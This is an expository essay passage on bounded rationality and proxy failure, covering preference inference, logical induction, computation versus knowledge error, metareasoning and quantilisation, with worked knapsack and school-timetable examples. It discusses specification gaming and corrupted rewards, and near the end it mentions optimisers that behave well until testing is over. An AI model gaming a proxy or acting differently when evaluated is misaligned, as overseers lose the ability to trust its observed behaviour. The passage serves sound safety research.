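Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanations based on habit or perfect planning need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must specify details such as why irrelevant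 numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last step but do not prove it, and the whole result assumes a programming language that can express basic operations briefly.

The same problem arises with beliefs. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) point out in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* that apparently irrational behaviour may be the best response to unusual prior beliefs. An observer who sees only that a school chose timetable B cannot tell whether the school examined only A and B, examined all five and wrongly believed that B teaches the most, or simply wants a moderate amount of drilling.

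### Assumptions that work in practice

In practice, researchers add assumptions about how people plan. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone chooses tea over coffee 88 percent of the time, tea must be worth about 2 units more to them, because e²/(1 + e²) is about 0.88. This assumption works fairly well when mistakes are random, but it leads the observer to interpret any repeated mistake as a preference. If the person chooses tea only because it is always at the front of the shelf, the estimate is wrong, and more observations from the same shelf will make the observer more confident in it.

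Researchers can instead allow for particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate the biases and the preferences together. Mindermann and Armstrong also describe work in which a program learns how people plan from examples labelled with the correct goal. The program starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational. These approaches can work well if the biases are of the expected kind, or if people plan the same way in new situations as in the labelled examples.

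Laboratory experiments avoid much of the problem by giving participants a goal. Drugowitsch and colleagues asked people to identify the correct deck and told them the answer after each choice, so the researchers could reasonably assume that participants were trying to answer correctly. Outside the laboratory, people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree with one another's judgements. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone.

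## Is a shortage of computation itself a kind of missing knowledge?

We can distinguish errors of missing knowledge from errors of insufficient computation only if they are two different kinds of error. On one view, unfinished calculation is a form of ignorance. On another, it is a separate shortage with its own remedy. A compromise is that knowledge and computation are distinct, but more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. A single puzzle can test all three views.

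A hiker can carry 265 units of weight and has ten items to choose from, each labelled with its value and weight.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The numbers come from *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018). The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, which are worth 375 and weigh exactly 265. A hiker who packs the items with the highest value per unit of weight takes items 1 to 5, worth 322, and has no room for more. The labels give all the information needed to find the better selection, so the shortfall of 53 is computation error. If the label on item 8 wrongly gave its weight as 117, the best selection would seem one unit too heavy and a complete search would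 return one worth 370, so the loss of 5 would be knowledge error.

### Unfinished calculation as ignorance

The hiker who packs items 1 to 5 doesn't know that items 2, 5 and 8 are best. The hiker would hesitate to bet on whether item 8 belongs in the best selection, just as with a coin that has landed out of sight, and might also pay to learn the answer. It seems natural to describe this state of mind with probabilities.

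Ordinary probability theory doesn't let a reasoner be uncertain about what follows logically from facts it is certain of. One of the standard axioms, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The axioms also entail that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. The labels imply that items 2, 5 and 8 are best, so anyone who is certain of the labels must also be certain of the answer. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

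The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. Suppose the hiker pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if item 1 belongs in the best selection. Item 1 doesn't belong, so the hiker is certain to lose. But the seller can be sure of this only after doing the calculation, and a seller who had looked at a hidden coin could cheat a perfectly rational buyer in the same way.

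The philosopher Ian Hacking developed a weaker standard in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). It judges people's probabilities against what is possible as far as they know, instead of what is logically possible. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and also proposed weakening the usual rules. Good later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic" and applied the idea to computer chess. On this account, the hiker may first give item 8 a 50 percent chance and then revise that figure while working through the options.

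These proposals allow a person to be uncertain about unproved consequences. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the rules until a proof arrives does not determine which probabilities the person should hold before then.

### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues answer with an imaginary market. The market sells a share in every statement of a formal language, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, and traders look for mistakes in the prices. If a share in a statement costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be guaranteed $1, without knowing what the statement means.

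A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose strategy a program can compute in polynomial time exploits the market. A trader's possible profits and losses are those it would have under any labelling of statements as true or false that is consistent with the proofs so far and with the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that considering all these labellings gives sensible prices even to statements that nobody can prove or refute. If shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure provability instead.

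The criterion guarantees that prices settle down, because if one kept moving below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could keep profiting for ever by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. If a program can quickly write out an endless list of theorems, then for large enough n, the price of the nth theorem is near $1 by day n, often long before its proof appears. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, the market eventually prices the claim that such a digit is a 7 at about 10 cents.

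Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a market. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones, caps their losses, and combines their trades, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combination can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must be a continuous function of the prices.

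The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it cannot focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. No program can calculate how long such a market will take to give each theorem a high price. If one could, it could also determine whether any statement has a proof, by checking whether the statement's price was high by the calculated time, and no program can do this for all statements.

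The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the market meets the criterion, so today's price for the hiker's claim about item 8 could be 1 cent or 99 cents. Logical induction shows that a coherent theory of uncertainty about calculations is possible, but it does not give the hiker a particular number to use.

It does support the single-shortage view in another way. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the market's statements could describe the pixels in a webcam image while others describe mathematics. A single market could then handle uncertainty about both the world and calculations.

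### Separate shortages, separate cures

Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless distinguish a shortage of computation from missing knowledge. To find out what a known program will do, someone has to look at the coin if the program depends on an unseen coin toss, but has to calculate if it depends on a distant digit of pi. Likewise, the hiker could weigh all ten items repeatedly without getting closer to the best selection.

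The boundary depends partly on how much calculation is needed. Most people would say that someone who can multiply knows what 12 × 13 is, even before working it out, but would not say the same of the hiker's puzzle. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the efficiency of a calculation matters philosophically as well as practically, and that considering it helps to clarify problems such as logical omniscience.

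In one important statistical method, the two shortages can be separated exactly. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives a variance for its estimate at every point. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so people usually approximate it and then treat the result as if it were exact. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead add the uncertainty that comes from the unfinished calculation:

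combined variance at x = [k(x,x) − k(x,X) K⁻¹ k(X,x)] + [k(x,X) (K⁻¹ − C) k(X,x)]

Here k(x,x) is the variance at x before any measurements, and k(x,X) describes how closely the function's value at x should follow its values at the measured points X. K contains the same information about the measured points themselves, plus the noise. The exact method needs K⁻¹, the inverse of K, and C is the approximation to it computed so far. The first bracket is the uncertainty from limited data, which would remain even after a complete calculation. The second is the uncertainty from limited computation, which disappears once C equals K⁻¹. Calculating either bracket alone takes a lot of computation, but K⁻¹ cancels when they are added, so calculating their sum takes much less.

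For example, suppose a laboratory is estimating a quantity with a prior variance of 1, and each reading has independent noise with a variance of 1. Once the laboratory has fully processed j readings, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + j).

| Readings taken | Readings processed | Variance from limited data | Variance from limited computation | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
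| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the laboratory has processed only one reading, taking 96 more does not reduce the total variance, because the part due to limited computation rises by as much as the part due to limited data falls. Once the laboratory has processed all four of its original readings, only new readings can reduce the variance below 0.20. The choice of calculation also matters, because if the laboratory starts by adding the four readings together, it extracts everything they contain in one step.

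Wenger and colleagues also prove that the combined variance limits the estimate's error, relative to the size of the function, as long as the function fits the model's assumptions. On real datasets with about 5,000 to 57,000 training examples, their method predicted better than a standard approximation that ignored computational uncertainty. It also used more computation, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to accounting for that uncertainty.

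Their mathematics also gives some support to the single-shortage view. They note that the combined result equals ordinary inference from a condensed version of the data. If the laboratory has processed one reading and left three unprocessed in a drawer, the variance is 0.50, the same as if it had taken only one reading. The laboratory can't tell from the uncertainty alone whether to open the drawer or repeat the experiment.

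### Sampling the hiker's puzzle

Bossaerts and colleagues compare the hiker's puzzle with a choice among ten securities, each of which will pay either $1 or nothing. Each security has a good or bad signal in each of 30 periods. The probability of a good signal is 0.7 if the security will pay and 0.3 if it will not. By Bayes' rule, each good signal multiplies the odds of payment by 7/3, and each bad signal divides them by 7/3. A security that will pay has 21 good signals and 9 bad ones on average, which would turn even odds into about 26,000 to 1.

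A simulated decision-maker then learned about the hiker's puzzle by sampling. It repeatedly packed random items until no more fit, compared the result with the best selection so far, and raised its belief in the items from the better of the two. After 30 tries, its beliefs were still moving up and down, and it was unclear which items belonged in the best selection.

There are only 82 ways to fill the pack so that nothing else fits. Checking them all takes 82 steps, whereas random draws would need about 244 tries for a 95 percent chance of finding the best one, if each selection is equally likely. (Bossaerts and colleagues say about 400, and put the chance of success within 30 tries at 5 percent, but their assumed chance of 1 in 82 per draw implies 31 percent.)

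This is weaker evidence against probability than it seems. Once the simulated decision-maker finds a better selection, it could set the probability that the worse one is best to zero and never draw it again, but its updating rule doesn't do this. A reasoner who ruled out each inferior selection and sampled only from the rest would also finish within 82 steps. The comparison shows that random sampling is a poor way to calculate, but probabilities might still describe the hiker's uncertainty well.

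Bossaerts and colleagues' evidence from people is more useful, because the difficulty varied while participants could always see every value and weight. They solved similar puzzles with 10 to 12 items. The difficulty measure, Sahni-k, is the number of items that a solver has to choose by trying every combination before the value-per-weight rule will fill in the rest correctly. The hiker's puzzle has k = 3, since the rule would add item 1 to any two of the three best items. About 77 percent of participants solved puzzles with k = 0, compared with about 7 percent for k = 4, even though they put more effort into harder puzzles. Missing data could not explain these failures.

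How people respond to the resulting uncertainty is less clear. Bossaerts's later review, *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that people neither treat it as rational decision theory recommends nor simply avoid it. The University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty because of complexity* distinguishes problems that are hard even with all the data from problems where causes are hard to infer from observations, but suggests that people respond to both by trying to control surprise instead of maximising rewards. A shortage of computation and a shortage of knowledge may therefore produce the same behaviour, even though they have different remedies.

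### Exchanging knowledge for computation

Someone who has solved the hiker's puzzle can write down the answer, and the next hiker can read it instead of calculating it. A table giving the best selection for every weight limit from 0 to 597, the total weight of the ten items, would have 598 rows. But if each item could have any of 100 values and 100 weights, a table covering every set of ten labels would need 10^40 rows for each limit. Stored answers can replace calculation only when the same problems keep coming up, and someone has to calculate those answers first.

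Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) put a price on deliberation in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. In their model, a decision-maker starts with a default choice, given by a probability q(x) for each option x, and deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x). If U(x) is the utility of option x, the decision-maker maximises

Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · ln( p(x)/q(x) )

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the final choice departs from the default, and 1/β is the penalty for each unit of departure. The best probabilities are proportional to q(x) · exp(β · U(x)). When β is near zero, deliberation is penalised so heavily that the decision-maker stays with the default. As β increases, the choice concentrates on the best of the options that the default allows.

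Suppose the hiker is equally likely by default to pack the selection worth 322 or the one worth 375, and β = 0.05. The hiker should then choose the better one 93 percent of the time. This gives an expected value of 371.5, or 362.5 after subtracting 9.0 for deliberation. Choosing the better one every time would give 375, but the deduction would rise to 13.9, leaving 361.1.

Knowledge sets the default from which deliberation starts. If the hiker at first considers all 82 full selections equally likely, picking out the best one takes log₂ 82 ≈ 6.4 bits of deliberation. If a friend has narrowed the possibilities to two, it takes only 1 bit, so the friend's tip replaces about 5.4 bits of deliberation.

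However, this charge doesn't measure the number of steps in a calculation. If someone had listed the 82 selections in order of value, the hiker could find the best one immediately, but moving from an even default to a certain choice would still count as 6.4 bits. Two problems can have the same charge and differ enormously in difficulty, so the model gives no general way to convert between facts and computing time.

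Computation can also replace some data. In standard information theory, processing data by fixed rules never adds information, because anyone with unlimited computation could have worked out the result from the original data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this is misleading for observers with limited computation. It defines "epiplexity" as the structure that such an observer can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to it. For example, a pseudorandom number generator produces its output from a short program and a starting number, but an observer without enough computation to work back to the starting number finds no useful pattern in the output.

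On this definition, a worked solution to the hiker's puzzle can teach a learner something, although an observer with unlimited computation would learn nothing from it beyond what the labels provide. The order of the data can also matter, since a large product is easy to check for someone who has already seen its factors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that its estimates of learnable structure track how well systems perform after training, and help identify changes to the data that improve performance in unfamiliar conditions.

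A stored answer can replace any calculation that somebody has completed. For example, if a secret 128-bit number generated a sequence, learning that number could save up to 2^128 guesses. But calculation can replace an observation only if the result already follows from what the person calculating knows. If the label on item 8 is missing and nothing else indicates its weight, the hiker has to weigh it.

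### What the choice changes for proxy failure

The five school timetables, with proxy values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and true values of 2, 4, 7, 5 and 1, show why the classification matters. Suppose the two shortages are separate, and the school examined only A and B and so chose B. If we complete the search before correcting the proxy, the computation error is −3, because the true value of the school's choice falls from 4 to 1. This is a reason not to search further on the same proxy.

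On the single-shortage view, the unexamined proxy values are things the school doesn't know. If it expects the other timetables to score below B, B is the best choice by its own beliefs. The whole shortfall of 3 becomes knowledge error, and the warning disappears. One then has to describe the move from B to E as learning true facts about test scores and making a worse choice as a result.

This is consistent with Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the theorem measures that value by the decision-maker's own probabilities and utilities. A school that cares only about test scores expects to gain from finding out that E scores highest, and by that measure it does. The theorem doesn't rule out a loss in learning if the scores are a poor guide to it. It also assumes that the decision-maker's probabilities obey the usual laws, and those of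 someone with unfinished calculations may not.

The single-shortage view must therefore also distinguish learning more about the proxy from learning more about the true goal. Wenger and colleagues' decomposition has a similar limit. They assume that their model is correct, so computation always reduces uncertainty in it. If the laboratory's instrument has a constant error that the model omits, processing more readings makes the laboratory more confident in the wrong value.

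If knowledge can replace computation, a small search budget also protects a school less than it seems to, because the school can copy the results of a search it couldn't run itself. Suppose a neighbouring school has examined all five timetables and tells the first school that E has the highest test scores. The first school can now adopt E without any further search, and the true value of its choice falls from 4 to 1.

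Ortega and colleagues' formula describes a more gradual version of the same failure. Suppose the school by default chooses A, B, C, D and E with probabilities of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent, and uses the proxy value as its utility.

| β | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deliberation) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1 |

More deliberation at first raises the expected true value and then lowers it. The initial gain depends on the default, which here favours timetables with little drilling. If the school instead starts with all five timetables equally likely, the expected true value is 3.8 without deliberation, and any move towards higher test scores reduces it.

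## What should be done about each error?

A bounded optimiser can gather facts to reduce knowledge error and calculate further to reduce computation error. Both take time or money, so it needs to estimate how much each would help. If neither can fix a bad proxy, the optimiser can still limit the damage by pursuing the proxy less strictly.

### What is a fact worth?

The value of information is the expected value of the choice a person would make after learning a fact, minus the expected value of the choice they would make now. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives pay-offs for three options. Suppose the options are crops. The first is equally likely to lose 1.5 or earn 1.5, the second is equally likely to earn 0.25 or 1.75, and the third earns a known amount. A soil test reveals what one crop would earn. Without a test, the farmer can expect to earn 1.

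| Value of testing | Third crop earns 0 | Third crop earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First crop only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second crop only | 0 | 0.375 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.50 |

If the third crop earns 0, testing only the second crop is worthless, because the farmer would plant it even after bad news. If the third crop earns 1, the test has value, because half the time it would bring bad news, and the farmer would then switch and gain 0.75. A fact has value only if it could change the choice, so its value depends on the alternatives. If each test costs 0.2, the farmer should begin by testing the first crop when the third earns 0 and the second crop when the third earns 1.

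The calculation relies on the farmer's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The farmer who extended a straight line beyond the tested fertiliser doses stood to lose 49 by using all 12 units. If that farmer is certain of the line, a trial at a high dose appears worthless. If the farmer gives the true curve even a 10 percent chance, a trial that shows which is correct is worth 0.1 × 49 = 4.9.

### When does correcting an estimate change the choice?

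Shrinking noisy estimates, the remedy for the optimiser's curse, can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. It can also do so when the options have different prior averages. For normal curves,

expected value = prior average + [var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))] · (estimate − prior average)

where G is the true value and X the error. Suppose that both variances are 1, and that one applicant scores 2 and comes from a group with an average ability of 0, while another scores 1.5 and comes from a group with an average of 1. Their expected abilities are 1 and 1.25, so the employer should prefer the lower score.

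The corrected estimates also help the employer decide whom to test again. Suppose one applicant's expected ability is 0.75 after a test with an error variance of 3, and another's is 1 after a test with an error variance of 1. Both come from a group with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One more test with an error variance of 1 is worth about 0.12 units of ability if the first applicant takes it and about 0.07 if the second does. Testing the first applicant is more useful, even though their expected ability is lower, because their earlier test was noisier and left their ability more uncertain.

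These corrections require some knowledge of the proxy's errors. *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect. If any error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel in expectation and the agent still maximises the proxy. But if the agent also knows that maximising the proxy is worse than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel, and its best choice can change.

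Among the five school timetables, E has the highest proxy value. Suppose the school currently uses A, knows that A's true value is 2, and learns that E is worse than A. It would reject E and choose D, which has the next highest proxy value. D's true value is 5, which is better than E's 1 but worse than C's 7. A reader of the essay objected that an agent in this position may find another policy that exploits the proxy in a different way. The school would avoid D only if it had a reason to think that D shares E's fault.

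### What is a calculation worth?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to calculations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their 1991 definition of the value of a computation. This value is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no computation has positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

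Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives a formula for a game program. Let α be the estimated value of the best move so far, and p(x) the probability density for a rival move's estimated value after further search. Before subtracting the cost, the benefit of that search is

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

For example, suppose the best move so far is worth 5 and a rival is worth 4. Further search will raise the rival's value to 7 with probability 1/4 and otherwise lower it to 3. The expected benefit is 1/4 × (7 − 5) = 0.5, so the search is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If the search could not raise the rival above 5, the program should skip it, however inaccurate the current estimate is.

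*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, by Russell and Wefald, applies this approach to the board game Othello. Their program beat a standard search with the same evaluation function while examining far fewer positions. Russell's later version won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep. Eight games are weak evidence of playing strength, but the program examined only about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of its opponent's 4.6 million.

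These programs evaluated each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this makes a reasoner stop too early. Suppose one option is worth 0.7 for certain, and the other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second option's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation of it subtracts 0.005 from the payoff. After s successes in n simulations, its expected value is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one success raises it from 1/2 to only 2/3. That is still below 0.7, so a program that treats the first simulation as the last won't run it. But two successes, which happen one time in three, would raise the expected value to 3/4. Planning for up to two simulations therefore raises the expected payoff by about 0.017, and the simulations subtract at most 0.010.

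The possible gain also limits how long to deliberate. In this example, knowing the chance of success exactly would be worth 0.045, so the best policy runs at most 0.045/0.005 = 9 simulations on average, though it can sometimes run more. Hay and colleagues describe a different problem in which successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough.

Calculating the value of a calculation also takes computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources spent on this kind of planning are no longer available for solving the problem. A rule that always found the best calculation could use more resources than it saved.

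### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing whole programs. For a given machine, a bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected result over the situations its designer expects it to meet:

best program = argmax V(l), over all programs l that the machine can run

V(l) includes the effects of delay and of any time the program spends deciding what to calculate.

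One of their examples is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use three procedures. The fast one takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. The machine earns nothing if no procedure finishes in time.

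| Program | Next letter arrives after exactly 10 seconds | Next letter arrives at a random time within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium, then slow | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best recommendations, so it is the right choice if the machine always has 10 seconds. If the next letter can arrive at any moment, the slow procedure finishes only 30 percent of the time and the medium one does better. A designer who tries to approximate the ideal choice as closely as possible would use the slow procedure in both cases.

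Russell and Subramanian suspect that programs designed to find the ideal choice eventually are a poor starting point for finding the best practical program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them would get the best results in chess tournaments, but nobody knows which. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs only for simple machines like the letter sorter.

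Bounded optimality takes the designer's goal and expectations about the world as given. If the goal is a bad proxy, a bounded-optimal program will pursue it as effectively as the machine allows.

### Should the next hour go on data or computation?

When both data and computing time are limited, improving one may mean neglecting the other. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analyse this choice for a program that learns to make predictions. They divide its error, compared with the best possible predictor, into three parts:

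excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error comes from the limited family of models and estimation error comes from the limited number of examples, so both are knowledge errors. Optimisation error comes from stopping before the best fit is found, so it is a computation error.

In one of their simpler bounds, estimation and optimisation error together are at most a constant times √(d/n) + ρ, where d is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of examples, and ρ is how far the program's fit to the examples falls short of the best fit. With 100 parameters, 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.01, √(d/n) + ρ is 0.11. Reducing ρ a hundredfold lowers this only to 0.1001, while using four times as many examples lowers it to 0.06.

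If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the program may as well optimise accurately. If time is scarce, a rough fit to many examples can predict better than an exact fit to a few. Which of the two is scarce also affects the choice of algorithm. Gradient descent examines all n examples before each adjustment and needs roughly κ · ln(1/ρ) adjustments, while stochastic gradient descent examines one example at a time and needs roughly νκ²/ρ adjustments. The constants κ and ν depend on the problem. The table shows how many times each method examines an example when n is one million, using the invented values κ = 10 and ν = 1.

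| Required accuracy ρ | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 million | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 138 million | 100 million |
| 0.000000001 | 207 million | 100 billion |

The stochastic method is much slower at finding an almost exact fit but much faster at finding a rough one. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic methods predict best when time is limited, despite being the worst optimisers. They derive this from upper bounds, assuming that the problem has a single lowest point and that future cases resemble the examples.

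### Limiting the pursuit of a bad proxy

If the designer can't repair the proxy, they can select less strictly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this through quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method as choosing at random from the top n percent of a distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

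Let D(a) be the probability of action a in a distribution that the designer trusts. A quantiliser ranks the actions by the proxy, takes actions from the top until they make up a fraction q of the total probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its original probability. (If the last action doesn't fit entirely, only part of its probability counts.) Its probability of choosing any action, Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from each action and is never negative, then

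Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A quantiliser that samples from the top 10 percent can do at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that samples from the top 1 percent at most a hundred times that distribution's harm. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, but the trusted distribution has to be safe enough for that multiple to be tolerable. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, sampling from the top 1 percent of that person's actions could raise the chance to one in 10,000.

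Suppose the school's trusted distribution is its past practice, in which it used timetables A to E with probabilities of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent.

| Fraction q | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (past practice) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

At q = 0.2, the school chooses C 75 percent of the time, D 20 percent and E 5 percent. Harm is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value. It is 3 for D, 9 for E and zero for the others. Past practice has an expected harm of 0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.21, so the limit at q = 0.2 is five times that, or 1.05. The actual expected harm is also 1.05, because D and E both fall within the top 20 percent.

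The best q in this example is easy to find only because the table includes the true values. *Embedded Agency* describes choosing q without them as an unsolved problem, because the designer has to estimate the expected error and decide how much risk to accept.

### When does a quantiliser help?

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisation offers the best guaranteed result when there is a limit on how far the proxy can understate an action's true value, but not on how far it can overstate it. Any other strategy multiplies the probability of some action by more than necessary, and that action may be harmful. A strategy that takes an action outside the trusted distribution has no guarantee.

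If the proxy can understate the true value without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitation gives a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. Each task had a deliberately poor proxy. For example, a one-legged robot meant to hop forward received a reward for leaning forward. On all three, a program that maximised the proxy did so at the expense of the true goal, and the quantilisers did better on that goal. But they clearly beat simple imitation only on the hopping task, and only when choosing from the top 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilisers had to learn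 from a limited number of demonstrations, and their imperfect imitation may have outweighed the benefit of selecting better demonstrations.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a guarantee for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with a high observed reward. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt and at least 1,000 states show a reward of 0.9 or more. At most a tenth of these high-reward states are corrupt, so the agent's expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward might always choose a corrupt one worth nothing. The guarantee is useful only if genuine high rewards are much more common than corrupt ones.

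Repeated choices weaken the protection. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent chooses from the top 10 percent at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times more likely than it is under the trusted distribution. If the agent instead ranks complete ten-step plans and chooses once from the top 10 percent, it makes any plan at most 10 times more likely, but it has to compare many more possibilities.

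### Penalising uncertainty

A designer who knows where the proxy is unreliable can use that knowledge directly. Suppose that the proxy M(a) differs from the true value G(a) by at most u(a). A pessimistic optimiser chooses the action with the highest M(a) − u(a), which is the lowest true value the action could have. Its choice then satisfies

G(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − u(chosen) ≥ M(best) − u(best) ≥ G(best) − 2u(best)

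so the shortfall is at most twice the uncertainty about the best action. Uncertainty about other actions doesn't affect this limit. An optimiser that simply maximises M has no such protection, because it may choose an action whose proxy value is badly wrong.

If the school knows that the proxy could be wrong by at most 0, 0, 1, 4 and 9 for timetables A to E, their pessimistic values are 2, 4, 5, 4 and 1. The school chooses C, the best timetable. If it knew only that the error was at most 9 for every timetable, it would subtract the same amount from each and still choose E. Like shrinkage, pessimism can change the choice only if it treats some options differently from others.

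Chang and colleagues' planning agent used a rougher version of this rule, keeping the lowest of ten value estimates without a guaranteed limit on the error. That version works only where the estimates differ, because if all ten contain the same error, the lowest is no more cautious than any other.

### Does a limit survive cheap computation?

Limiting optimisation loses value when the proxy is good. If the proxy in the school example were exact, the quantiliser with q = 0.2 would get 6.6 on average instead of 10. A quantiliser also rarely finds new solutions. If the best action has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser needs a q of about two in a million to choose it half the time, which multiplies the limit on harm by 500,000. Taylor proposes applying the restriction selectively. MIRI describes a variant that must have a low impact only within a particular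 domain.

A school that avoids timetable E only because it can't examine all five will lose that protection when it buys a faster computer. Best-of-n selection from a trusted distribution has the same problem. The chance that n samples include a particular action is at most n times its original probability, so best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as choosing from the top 10 percent. If a faster computer increases n to 1,000, that limit becomes a hundred times higher.

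A quantiliser with a fixed q avoids this weakness because more computation doesn't make its selection stricter. If q is 10 percent, it can draw 1,000 samples and choose at random from the best 100, or draw a million and choose at random from the best 100,000. The larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the top 10 percent.

The quantiliser might still hand the decision to a program that maximises the proxy. MIRI replies that it will avoid doing so if such delegation is very rare in the trusted distribution. If a person would delegate in this way once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will do so at most once in 100,000. The argument is weaker where people routinely hand decisions to powerful optimisers, because delegation is then common in the trusted distribution.

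A designer could also start with a large q and reduce it gradually, stopping if the true results get worse. But *Embedded Agency* warns that some failures don't appear until optimisation is strong. In particular, people or programs trying to exploit the proxy have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

A fixed q protects the school only as long as nobody lowers it. Every reduction in q raises the school's expected test scores, so the school would keep lowering q until it always chose E if it judged its method by those scores.
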